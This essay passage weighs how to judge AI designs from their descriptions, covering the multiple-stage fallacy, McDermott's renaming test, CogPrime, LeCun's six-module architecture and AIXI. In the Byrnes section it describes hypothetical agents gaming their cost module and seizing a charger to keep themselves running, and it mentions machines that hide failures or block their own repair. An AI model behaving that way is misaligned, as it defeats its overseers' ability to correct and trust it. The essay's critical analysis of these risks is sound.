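Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks calculations of this kind make a mistake he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Arbital's page *Multiple stage fallacy* sets out his case, using a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as its main example. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, based on six stages that Trump had to get through with at best a 50 per cent chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put the chance at 75 per cent.

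According to Arbital, a low figure may have been reasonable in 2015. Silver's more likely mistake was in the last two stages, where he needed to estimate the chances of a Trump who had already won the first four, and who would therefore be a stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind. Arbital's other objections are that people overlook alternative routes and tend to guess middling probabilities, and that a motivated sceptic can always list more stages.

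All of these complaints apply to the five-part design. If each part has a 95 per cent chance of working but a cautious reader writes down 80, the reader gives the whole design 33 per cent when the right answer is 77. With ten parts, the reader gets 11 per cent when the right answer is 60. A sceptic could also split each of the five parts in two and give every half 80 per cent, which lowers the total to 11 without any change to the design. Each half would need about 89 per cent to match the original estimate. This is like the unpacking effect in the medical experiments, and sceptics can exploit it as easily as enthusiasts can. Arbital adds that people who have read about the conjunction fallacy may find such calculations especially persuasive.

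Yudkowsky called the method "a doomed methodology" and concluded that nobody should use it. He had singled out a blog post in which Jeff Kaufman estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps and that he could see only one plausible route to revival. He agreed that it is hard to adjust one's views far enough when imagining that the earlier steps have succeeded. He also admitted that the many "other" categories in his first version added up to a 75 per cent chance of failure. But he pointed out that Yudkowsky had given only two examples of the method going wrong. Businesses use it all the time to estimate how many people will complete a series of steps, and Kaufman thought they do much better this way than by guessing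 the total.

Kaufman seems right that the method is worth keeping. The two examples prove little, because one surprising nomination can't show that 2 per cent was too low, and nobody yet knows whether cryonics works. The rule also holds for any events: P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B). Yudkowsky objects to the numbers people put into it.

These complaints are serious, however, for a new AI design. A business can measure how many people go on from one step to the next, but designers of a new kind of AI have no such record. Multiplying their guesses gives a poor final estimate, but it can still show what an optimist has to believe. Someone who gives a design with ten independent required parts an 80 per cent chance of working must think that each part has a chance of about 98 per cent, and we can reasonably ask why.

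The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* suggests that a long list of alternatives can make success look too likely, just as a long list of requirements can make it look too unlikely. Ten independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each give a 65 per cent chance that at least one works. If the true figure for each is 2 per cent, that chance is only 18 per cent.

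The same arithmetic appears in arguments about whether AI will cause a disaster. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the case for danger into six premises, and multiplying their probabilities can make a catastrophe look unlikely. Anyone who rejects that calculation as a multiple-stage fallacy should be careful about dismissing a safety design the same way.

### This exact design, or some design of its kind

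A blueprint can support the claim that this exact design works, or the claim that some design of this kind works, and detail affects the two differently. Each added detail that has to be right lowers the chance that the exact design works as written, or at best leaves it unchanged. It needn't lower the chance that some design of this kind works, because another designer can replace a detail that turns out to be wrong. A well-worked example may even make such designs look more promising, by showing a way around a problem that had seemed impossible.

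The missing cladding in Rickover's academic reactor, for example, was a good objection to the design as written, but a critic would have been wrong to conclude from it that no such reactor could work, because later ones did.

Suppose a family contains three independent designs, each with a 33 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is about 70 per cent. If engineers test one and it fails, that design's chance drops to zero, but the family's chance only falls to about 55 per cent. Designs in the same family usually share some assumptions, so a real failure would probably lower the family's chance further.

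Arguments about blueprints often go wrong because people switch between claiming that an exact design works and claiming that some design in its family does. An author persuades readers with the details of a design, then replies that a component was only an example when a critic shows it can't work. That may be a fair defence of the family, but it means the component's details weren't evidence for the family either, and readers should drop any confidence those details gave them. Which claim matters depends on the decision. A research funder can bet on the family, but a government that wants to relax its other precautions needs an exact design that works.

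### Carrying out the ideas

Few studies compare experts' opinions of proposals with the results of carrying them out. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) did so for 43 proposals for research on language models. Human researchers had written 19 of them, and an AI system using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, had written the other 24. Experts had scored all 43 in an earlier study.

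Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and let them choose topics, then gave each a random idea from those topics without revealing who had written it. The researchers had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Each wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the results from 1 to 10.

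| Average score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Before anyone carried them out, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ones on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, though with only 43 ideas this reversal could be chance. The AI ideas' scores also fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure, which is a firmer result.

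Some of the details that had impressed the first reviewers were missing from the finished projects. One AI proposal included a study in which native speakers of different languages would judge a model's answers, which a reviewer had thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer complained about the lack of human evaluation. Human studies were replaced in this way for six AI ideas and no human ideas. Another AI proposal called for a dataset that does not exist. But these problems explain only a small part of the drop, which was about as large when Si and colleagues left out the six ideas.

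The reviewers also judged different things before and after the work was done. Beforehand, they often assumed that a method would succeed and asked how interesting that would be. Afterwards, they could see whether it had beaten simpler methods, how much computing it needed and whether the experiments were sound. The early scores barely predicted the later ones. For effectiveness, the correlation was 0.17 among AI ideas and 0.02 among human ideas, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. But with so few ideas, even a correlation of 0.3 could easily be chance, so the first reviewers could still have had some modest skill.

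The study also covered only ideas about prompting, or finding better ways to phrase instructions to a language model, and these were meant to be feasible within three months. The "after" scores are still opinions, and they came from different reviewers than the "before" scores. Si and colleagues did not vary the proposals' level of detail, so the results show that experts can badly misjudge a plausible proposal, but not that detail misled them. A blueprint for a whole AI system would take far longer to test, and its reviewers would have even less evidence to judge it by.

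### How much evidence a description contains

Descriptions may contain evidence that human readers fail to use. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked experts and a language model which of two methods from published papers had performed better, without showing them the results. On 45 difficult pairs, the majority vote of five experts was right 48.9 per cent of the time, about as good as guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to look up older papers was right on 64.4 per cent of the same pairs and 77 per cent of the full test of 1,585.

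A prediction that is right 77 per cent of the time has a likelihood ratio of roughly 77 to 23, or about 3.3, while the experts' vote had a ratio of about 1. The trained system did not seem to rely mainly on detail, since its accuracy was 78 per cent when the better method had the more detailed and technical description and 71 per cent when it did not. Mathematically complex ideas that performed badly often misled human experts.

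The trained system also predicted the results of 33 comparisons drawn from the execution study's unpublished ideas. It was right about 21 of them, or 63.6 per cent. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this is only weak support.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports much the same result with a far smaller model. After training, the model chose the better of two methods 77.1 per cent of the time, against 61.1 per cent for GPT-5 without such training. In both studies, however, nearly all the methods came from papers whose authors had already got them to run, and choosing the better of two working methods is a different task from deciding whether anyone can build a design at all.

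An AI judge without such training may be worse than having no judge. *HindSight* (2026) compared 200 AI-generated ideas with papers published later. Ideas that a language model rated as more novel were somewhat less likely to match a real paper, with a correlation of −0.29. This doesn't show that the ideas were bad, since an unusual idea might be a good one that nobody has tried.

For some research, people can now test ideas with little effort instead of relying on descriptions. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns written ideas into code and runs the experiments. By trying many ideas and building on the best ones, the system cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set standard from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the best human solution took 2.1. On a second task, it raised a small model's accuracy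 at mathematics from 48.0 per cent to 69.4, slightly above the best student's result in a Stanford course. But both tasks started from working code and had a score that a computer could measure within hours, and a blueprint for a new kind of verifier usually has neither.

A failed test can also be hard to interpret. *IdeaScientist* (2026) points out that carrying out an idea tests the skill of whoever does it as well as the idea. On the mathematics task, 84 per cent of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas ran successfully when Claude wrote the code, but only 42 per cent did when GPT-5 wrote it. Likewise, a team may fail to build a hard component for reasons that another team could overcome. So a failed attempt should usually lower the odds by much less than a success would raise them. In the earlier illustration, demonstrating the hardest part multiplies the odds by ten, while the lack of a demonstration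 roughly halves them.

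## Cognitive architectures: named modules in place of working parts

Si and colleagues could test research ideas because one person could carry out each idea. Nobody can test a cognitive architecture this way, because some of its modules usually depend on research that nobody has done yet. Readers have to judge the design from its description, much of which consists of names such as "perception", "memory" and "planner".

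### McDermott's renaming test

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues were fooling themselves with names like these, which he called *wishful mnemonics*. A programmer who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to show, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 does some part of understanding.

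One of his examples was the General Problem Solver, an early puzzle-solving program that caused a lot of excitement. According to C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver*, he thought it should have been called the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher". That name describes how the program works without implying that it can solve problems in general.

McDermott accepted that naming a part by its purpose is normal in programming. Programmers often outline a program this way and fill in the details later. They can safely write SORT because there are many known ways to sort a list and any of them will do. But someone who writes UNDERSTAND is usually hoping to produce the first version that works. A blueprint can contain both kinds of label, and they look the same on the page.

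A suggestive name does little harm if it refers to an exact procedure. For example, today's language models have an "attention" mechanism whose central formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. Q, K and V are tables of numbers computed from the text, with a row for each word or piece of a word, and d is the length of a row in Q or K. The formula scores how well each row of Q matches each row of K, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the rows of V. A programmer could build this just as easily if it were called G0034, whether or not it resembles human attention.

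Tests can have wishful names too. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, pointed out in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to measure, such as the "General Language Understanding Evaluation". When programs beat the human scores on such tests, headlines said that machines now understood language better than people, although some programs had learned statistical shortcuts that worked only on the test. Language models have improved enormously since then, but we still can't tell what a test measures from its name. If a safety component scores 95 per cent on a "harm understanding" test, we need to know what the questions were before concluding that it understands harm.

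### Why boxes and arrows feel like an explanation

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Dreams of AI Design* argues that these names are so convincing because people can't observe how their own minds do most of their work. When they read that a machine is "contemplative", they imagine being contemplative and use that to predict what the machine would do. Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood, and that humans were calmer than other animals because their brains were larger. Someone could draw an arrow from "cold blood" to "contemplativeness" and conclude we should build a calmer AI by cooling the computer. The arrow would seem to explain something only because the reader already has a brain that can contemplate.

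If this is right, designs for minds should be especially prone to the illusion of explanatory depth, because readers can fill gaps in the description by imagining being the mind described, which they can't do with a device like a crossbow.

Yudkowsky contrasted such diagrams with work that had turned a word for a mental process into a calculation, such as Judea Pearl's work on reasoning about causes. Suppose a burglary and an earthquake each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of happening on a given night, and either one always sets off your burglar alarm. When the alarm rings, the chance of a burglary is about 50 per cent. If you then learn there was an earthquake, that chance drops back to 0.1 per cent, because the earthquake already explains the alarm. People make this adjustment without knowing how, but a program needs the rule. Yudkowsky admitted that such a rule is only a first step,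 since somebody still has to say where the hypotheses come from.

His conclusion went much further. He wrote that AI designs made of human parts are "only dreams", and he mocked people who built a "massively parallel neural net" modelled on the brain and were shocked when nothing much happened. Large neural networks now underlie nearly all the most capable AI systems, so the essay was a poor guide to which approach would work. But neural networks pass McDermott's test, because their builders could write down every step of the training procedure, even though they couldn't say what the trained network would know or why. People can therefore build a design before anyone understands it in Yudkowsky's sense, but only if someone has a procedure for building it.

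### Renaming a three-box safety diagram

Suppose a company publishes a safety diagram with three boxes. An Intent Reader works out what the user wants, a Conscience judges whether it would do harm, and a Guardian blocks whatever the Conscience rejects. If we replace the names with arbitrary labels, the diagram shows only that text goes into G0034, which sends something to G0035, which sends something else to G0036, which sometimes stops the output. Only G0036 is clearly buildable, because any programmer can write a switch that blocks an output when it receives a 1.

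An engineer would need at least four things to build the other two:

- The input and output types. G0034 might produce a sentence, a list of goals or a probability for each of 500 possible goals, and G0035 has to be able to read it.
- The algorithm, or at least the kind of procedure that turns the input into the output.
- The training signal, if the part learns. People might label requests as harmful, for instance, in which case the part learns what those people tend to flag.
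- The error rate, together with the cases on which someone measured it.

Suppose the company supplies all this for the Conscience, and reports that it catches 98 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of harmless ones. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, then out of a million requests it will catch 98 of the 100 harmful ones and reject 9,999 harmless ones. About 99 per cent of what the Guardian blocks will be harmless. With these figures, which a box marked "Conscience" does not provide, customers can decide whether they would accept that, and critics can ask how many more than two harmful requests would get through if people kept rewording them.

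Filling in the four items doesn't make a component good, and a design can be worth pursuing while some of them are blank. But listing them reveals the blanks, which can be hard to find in a long design.

### *Creating Friendly AI*

Seven years before he criticised boxes and arrows, Yudkowsky (2001) tried in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* to describe the architecture that a benevolent AI would need. The document runs to nearly 280 pages, including almost 150 on the design itself and more than 40 of glossary. The design's parts have names such as "wisdom tournaments", "layered mistake detection" and "causal validity semantics".

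The most important idea is that the AI should treat its current goals as its best guess about something outside itself, rather than as final. It should treat what its programmers say as evidence about the right answer. If they tell it that a goal was a mistake, it should want to correct the goal.

Part of this design still describes a mechanism after the renaming. G0034 could hold a probability for each possible goal and use Bayes's theorem to update the probabilities when a programmer makes a statement. But this requires knowing how likely the programmer would be to make that statement if each goal were the right one. Yudkowsky's own example shows when this is easy. He imagined a planet whose political parties fight over which side of the road to drive on, although both want fewer accidents. An AI traffic controller can settle the dispute by finding out which side causes fewer accidents,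 because accidents can be counted.

Friendliness had no similar measure. Yudkowsky offered a summary, "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", and said it was meant to make sense to other humans, not to an early AI. He hoped an AI could learn to understand the complicated judgments people use when they call something friendly. That may be possible, but it is the hardest part of the problem, and the rest of the design depends on it. The document also took its general theory of AI from another of his designs, which nobody had built either.

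The difficulty was not obvious to every informed reader at the time. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and then chief technology officer of Webmind, called the text "the most intelligent writing about AI" he had read in years. K. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, also praised it.

Yudkowsky later disowned it. He has told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. His chapter *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012) opens by warning that people are too quick to conclude that they understand AI. In a reply printed with the chapter, the philosopher Colin Allen complained that its advice was like telling a stockbroker to "buy low, sell high". He wanted to know which of the architectures other people had proposed were on the right track. His complaint seems fair to me as far as it goes, since warnings alone don't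 give anyone a design to build.

The document's central idea has more support than the document as a whole. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues defined a game in which a robot tries to give a person what they want, but has to learn what that is from what the person does. Their version has equations and small worked examples, which are some evidence that a design of this general kind could work, but not that wisdom tournaments would.

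### CogPrime and cognitive synergy

Goertzel's own design, CogPrime, is much closer to working software. He, Cassio Pennachin and Nil Geisweiller described it in the two thick volumes of *Engineering General Intelligence* (2014), and volunteers and small teams have been writing code for it since 2008 in an open-source project called OpenCog. CogPrime's main parts share a store of knowledge called the AtomSpace, a large network of linked items. One component draws uncertain conclusions from the store, another evolves small programs to solve problems, a third selects the items that should get attention, and a fourth handles motivation.

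Several of these parts easily pass the renaming test. The reasoning component, Probabilistic Logic Networks, has a formula for chaining two uncertain facts. Suppose a household robot knows that 90 per cent of cups are ceramic and that 80 per cent of ceramic objects break when dropped. It also knows that half of all objects in the house are ceramic and that 60 per cent of all objects break when dropped. It can calculate that 40 per cent of non-ceramic objects break, since (0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8) ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. A cup therefore has a 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 76 per cent, chance of breaking. This assumes that ceramic cups are as fragile as other ceramic objects, which may be wrong, but a critic can see the assumption and test it.

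A reasoner like this has far too many facts it could chain together. Each of the other components has a similar problem, because the number of possibilities grows much faster than a computer can search them. Goertzel's solution is *cognitive synergy*, in which components help each other when they get stuck. The attention component might select which facts the reasoner tries first, and the reasoner might identify which programs are worth evolving. CogPrime therefore depends mainly on how well its components interact.

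Goertzel has also argued that this synergy may be "tricky", meaning that most of the benefit might appear only when all the parts are in place. An 80 per cent complete system could then perform far less than 80 per cent as well as the finished one. This is possible, since many machines don't work until every part is installed. But if it's true, poor results from a partial system are very weak evidence against the design, and its defenders can't cite the partial system as evidence for it either.

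Researchers could get around this problem by testing connected components in pairs. If the reasoner needs 10,000 steps to reach a conclusion alone and 500 with the attention component, the benefit is measurable, and researchers could check whether it grows or shrinks on larger problems. If the pairs consistently showed no benefit, that would not refute the strongest version of the tricky-synergy claim, but it should make people less willing to fund the remaining parts.

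In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)", but no system built on his designs had reached human-level intelligence ten years later, and none has since. OpenCog did produce usable software. Researchers applied its program-evolving component to biological data, and the makers of the humanoid robot Sophia used parts of OpenCog in it. Goertzel could reasonably reply that his forecast depended on a serious effort, and that OpenCog never had the money or staff for one. The missed forecast is therefore stronger evidence against his schedule than against his design.

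The project has since started again with OpenCog Hyperon, a rewrite with a new programming language, MeTTa, and an AtomSpace meant to run across many machines. An alpha version came out in 2024. Ireson-Paine's *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* recounts McDermott's mockery of researchers who treat finding the faults in version I of a program as an achievement in itself. Hyperon's developers have done more than that, since they have written and released much of the second version. Faster shared storage might also remove a real obstacle. But the old question about synergy remains, and nobody seems to have published a test showing that the combined parts solve hard problems that the separate ones can't.

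### LeCun's six modules

The most influential recent design of this kind comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist when he published it. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, presented it as a "position paper" and said that almost all of its ideas had appeared before. He wanted to show how they could fit together. There are six modules:

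- *Perception* estimates the current state of the world from sensors.
- The *world model* predicts what would happen after a series of actions.
- The *cost* module gives each state a single number, its "energy", which is higher the worse the state is for the agent.
- The *actor* proposes actions and looks for the series with the lowest predicted cost.
- *Short-term memory* keeps track of states and their costs.
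- The *configurator* adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

Suppose a robot has to move a cup. Perception locates the cup, the actor proposes a series of arm movements, the world model predicts where the cup would end up, and the cost module scores the result. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also explains that all the modules are supposed to be *differentiable*. The actor can therefore calculate how a small change to each movement would change the score, and keep adjusting them until the score stops improving. The robot makes the first movement, looks again and repeats the process. Engineers have controlled machines in roughly this way since the 1950s, although usually with models they wrote by hand.

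The arrows in this diagram have definite meanings, and LeCun acknowledged some of the gaps. He named two essential questions that a builder would have to answer: how the world model should represent several possible futures, and how to train it.

The design's safety depends on the cost module. Its output, the total energy, is the sum of an *intrinsic cost*, which scores the state itself, and the estimate of a *critic*, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs. The intrinsic cost must be hard-wired so that the agent's basic drives can't drift. LeCun suggested that it could include terms such as hunger, curiosity and "perceiving joy in nearby humans". If we replace the cost module's name with an arbitrary label, G0034, we still know that it turns a state of the world into one number. We don't know how it calculates that number, and the agent's behaviour depends on the calculation more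 than on anything else in the diagram.

### The trouble with "joy in nearby humans"

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, had proposed something similar in 2001. He suggested that simple machines could learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and that builders could then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky objected in *Magical Categories* that such a machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine could certainly tell a smiley face from a happy person.

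Yudkowsky answered that the examples don't determine the category. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. Any realistic set of labelled photographs is consistent with an enormous number of these ways of sorting. A learning system won't necessarily choose a strange one, and modern image classifiers generalise very well to ordinary photographs. The worry is about unusual cases, which a powerful planner may search for.

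Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, applied a similar argument to LeCun's design in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). LeCun had described the human-friendly terms in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how someone would build them. He imagined that people would score video frames for how much joy, praise or pain they showed, a neural network would learn to copy the scores, and builders would then freeze that network inside the intrinsic cost.

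An agent with this module might get excellent scores by keeping people in bed on a heroin drip while they thanked it. It might also discover that certain video textures trick the network into giving very high scores, and spend its time making them. Byrnes pointed out that this kind of error can enter in two places, because the frozen network and the critic that predicts the costs of a new plan both have to judge situations unlike any they learned from. In both cases, the agent's search for low costs tends to find the errors.

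Byrnes also thought some of the other drives would cause trouble by themselves. An agent that dislikes a low battery and realises that people might not recharge it has a reason to gain control of the charger. Removing hunger from the list wouldn't solve this, because almost any goal gives an agent some reason to keep itself running and gain resources. He did not claim that the problem was insoluble, since most humans have some intrinsic kindness and some mechanism must produce it, but he argued that nobody yet knows what code to put in the module.

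His account of the heroin drip may be unfair to what LeCun had in mind, but the general objection doesn't depend on that account or on what the module is called. It applies to any G0034 that scores situations by copying human labels and is part of a system that searches widely for low scores.

LeCun's description of the interfaces also has two difficulties. The intrinsic cost never changes, but the perception module that feeds it keeps learning. Suppose the third number in perception's output means "a person is in pain" when builders freeze the cost module. Further training might move that information elsewhere, while the cost module keeps reading the third number. LeCun also allowed the configurator to modulate the intrinsic cost for different tasks. If that includes turning down the term for human pain, hard-wiring the term doesn't protect anyone. A builder could probably restrict the configurator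 or freeze part of perception, but each restriction might make the agent less capable, and the diagram doesn't show by how much.

LeCun's public answers to this sort of worry have mostly been about AI in general. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, which evolved in some animals but which engineers need not build into machines. That is a good reply to the claim that any intelligent machine will want power for its own sake, but it doesn't address the battery example, where the agent wants only to stay charged.

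By July 2023 LeCun (2023) was presenting the same modules as "Objective-Driven AI". In his talks he has described fixed "guardrail" objectives that the system would have to satisfy while doing its task, and he has compared AI safety to aviation, which engineers made safe through long testing and refinement. Guardrails may be easier to write than joy, since a program can check a rule such as "keep the arm below this speed when a person is within two metres". But such rules cover only the dangers people thought of when writing them. The aviation comparison is much weaker for a machine that could hide a failure or prevent its own repair than for machines whose failures engineers can observe and survive.

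### What V-JEPA 2 demonstrated

Later work has tested part of the design. In 2025 Mido Assran, Adrien Bardes and colleagues at Meta published *V-JEPA 2*, a model that learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the missing parts of each clip. It predicted a compressed description of each missing part rather than the individual pixels, and that description can leave out details like the exact movement of leaves. The researchers then trained a second version on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict the effects of an arm's movements.

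They used this system to control robot arms in two laboratories that had not supplied any training data. The robot received a photograph of the desired result, and the system searched for the movements whose predicted outcome best matched it. Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80 per cent at picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them down elsewhere. These results demonstrate perception, a short-range world model and an actor working together.

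The tasks were short, though, and even an 80 per cent chance of success on each move gives only about an 11 per cent chance of completing ten independent moves. For the longer tasks, the researchers also supplied photographs of the intermediate steps, which LeCun's full design would have to plan for itself. The cost function was just the difference between the predicted outcome and the photograph. The experiments had no configurator, no critic that learned to predict future discomfort, and no intrinsic cost that gave weight to human welfare.

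Randall Balestriero and LeCun's *LeJEPA* (2025) dealt with a different obstacle. A model that predicts its own descriptions can give everything the same description, which makes every prediction correct but useless. *LeJEPA* discourages this by forcing the descriptions to spread out in a particular way. The method makes this kind of world model easier to train but doesn't help determine what the cost module should contain.

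LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and started a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to develop systems based on world models. Its investors can make money if any design of this general kind proves useful, so their support is weak evidence that all six modules will work as he drew them.

### The case for sketching the whole first

Defenders of these designs can argue that someone has to draw the whole system before anyone can test how the parts fit. A team that works only on perception has no reason to ask whether a frozen cost module will still be able to use the perception module's output in a year. Byrnes could write a specific objection because LeCun had drawn a particular module and said what went into it. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* then answered Byrnes by proposing changes to the architecture. That exchange is useful even if nobody builds the modified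 architecture, and the reply suggested that practice at finding flaws in such designs will help once AI systems start producing designs like these.

Despite his complaints, McDermott was proud of his field's willingness to explore weird ideas, which he thought was the only way to make progress. Allen likewise described engineering as changing inherited designs through repeated testing. On this view, a rough architecture gives people a design to start changing.

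This seems right, but it is mainly a reason to build a crude version of the whole system as early as possible. Researchers could put all six of LeCun's modules into a simulated room with a few objects and one simulated person. They could freeze the intrinsic cost, let perception keep learning, and measure how often the agent still noticed when the person was in pain. A bad result would give the designers something to fix before they spent years improving the world model, though a good result would not show that the design works in a city.

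Byrnes also objected to treating the proposal as an early sketch. He compared it to a plan for engineering a new intelligent species that gave only a few vague sentences to whether the species would care about humans. A bad world model is obvious when the robot drops the cup, but a robot with a bad intrinsic cost may do its job very well for a long time, which hides the flaw. A sketch can therefore reasonably leave most modules for later, but it is a much worse idea to leave the intrinsic cost, because that module determines what the system is trying to do.

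### How far each design gets

On the four questions of feasibility, the three designs differ most on whether anyone can build the components.

| Design | Possible in principle? | Can someone build each component? | Do they work together at scale? | Safe, at an acceptable cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Creating Friendly AI* | Perhaps; some humans are reliably kind | No; it lacks a usable measure of friendliness | Untested | Untested |
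| CogPrime | Probably | Many exist as software, but not at the level a full mind needs | Not shown, and the design depends on it | Largely untested |
| LeCun's architecture | Probably; animals perceive, predict and plan | Perception and short-range prediction, yes; the configurator and a safe intrinsic cost, not yet | Three of the six, on short tasks with a robot arm | Not shown |

Progress on the third question could make the fourth more urgent. V-JEPA 2 worked without an intrinsic cost because a photograph was enough to specify the robot's goal. A much better world model would also be useful without one, so a company could sell a capable planner long before anyone knew how to write the module meant to keep it safe.

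## AIXI and its approximations: an exact definition that cannot be run

Like LeCun's robot, AIXI predicts what its actions would lead to and chooses the ones with the best predicted score. But Hutter, who introduced AIXI in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, defined every part mathematically, so the definition would still hold if someone renamed the parts G0034 and G0035. It remains unclear how many of AIXI's properties also hold for the simpler versions that a computer can run.

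### The equation, term by term

At each step t, an agent takes an action a and then receives an observation o and a reward r. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write AIXI's choice of action like this:

aₜ = argmax_{aₜ} Σ_{oₜrₜ} … max_{aₜ₊ₘ} Σ_{oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ} [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₜ₊ₘ) = o₁r₁…oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The equation is easiest to read from right to left. U is a universal computer, which can run any program, q is a program for it, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. The last sum includes only programs that, given the agent's actions, output exactly the observations and rewards the agent has already received, followed by those in one imagined continuation. Each program contributes 2^(−ℓ(q)), so every extra bit halves its weight.

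Suppose an agent has pressed a button three times and received a reward of 1 each time. A 10-bit program that always gives a reward of 1 fits this history, and so does a 15-bit program that stops giving rewards after the third press. The shorter program has 32 times the weight. If these were the only two programs, AIXI would assign a probability of about 97 per cent to a fourth reward.

The square brackets contain the total reward of an imagined future, and m is the *horizon*, the number of steps ahead AIXI looks. The terms before the brackets alternate because the agent controls its actions but not what happens next. At each future step, AIXI assumes it will take the best action (max) and averages over the possible observations and rewards (Σ), using the programs' weights.

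Veness and colleagues used a test problem that shows why the alternation matters. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for finding the gold, loses 100 for finding the tiger, and loses 1 each time it listens, which gives the tiger's position correctly 85 per cent of the time. With two actions left, it should listen twice and lose 2, because listening once and then opening a door loses 7.5 on average. With three actions left, it can listen twice and open a door only if it hears the tiger in the same place both times, which gains about 2.7 on average. The best third action depends on what the agent has heard, and the agent can find this plan only if its horizon is long enough. AIXI would also have to learn the rules from experience.

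### What "optimal" leaves out

AIXI has an impressive learning guarantee. If the shortest program that can generate its environment has K bits, AIXI's expected squared prediction errors add up to at most K × ln 2, however long it lives. If K is 1,000, that limit is about 693. Hutter wrote in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) that there were strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible".

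But this guarantee covers only how much experience AIXI needs and ignores computing time. Hutter's example is a message encrypted with RSA, a widely used method whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. A short program can decrypt the message by trying every possible factor, so AIXI needs very little information to learn how to do it, even though no practical computer could finish the job. An agent can therefore be optimal by Hutter's definition while depending on calculations that nobody can carry out.

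No computer can run AIXI exactly, however fast it is. The sum covers infinitely many programs, and some of them run forever without producing the required bits. No general method can identify all of these programs, because such a method would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* describes the weighted sum as enumerable but not computable. A computer can get closer to the true total by running more programs for longer, but it can't determine how close it is.

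### The cost of the bounded version

Hutter dealt with this by designing AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps to choose an action. It works as follows:

1. Before it starts, it writes out every string of a certain length and keeps the strings that are valid proofs that some program never overstates the reward it can expect.
2. It discards any of these programs that are longer than l bits.
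3. At each turn, it runs all the remaining programs for up to t steps. Each one proposes an action and claims an expected reward.
4. It takes the action with the highest claim.

AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, considers only programs that are at most l bits long and run for at most t steps per action. Hutter proved that it does at least as well as any program within those limits, if programs are ranked by the rewards they can justify claiming. But it needs on the order of t·2^l steps for each action. If l is 1,000 bits, enough for only 125 characters of text, that is about 10^301 times t. Faster computers hardly help, because doubling the speed allows programs only one bit longer.

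The preparation takes even longer. Checking all proofs of up to p bits takes on the order of p²·2^p steps, and a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. If proofs can be up to 10,000 bits long, that is about 10^3,018 steps before the first action.

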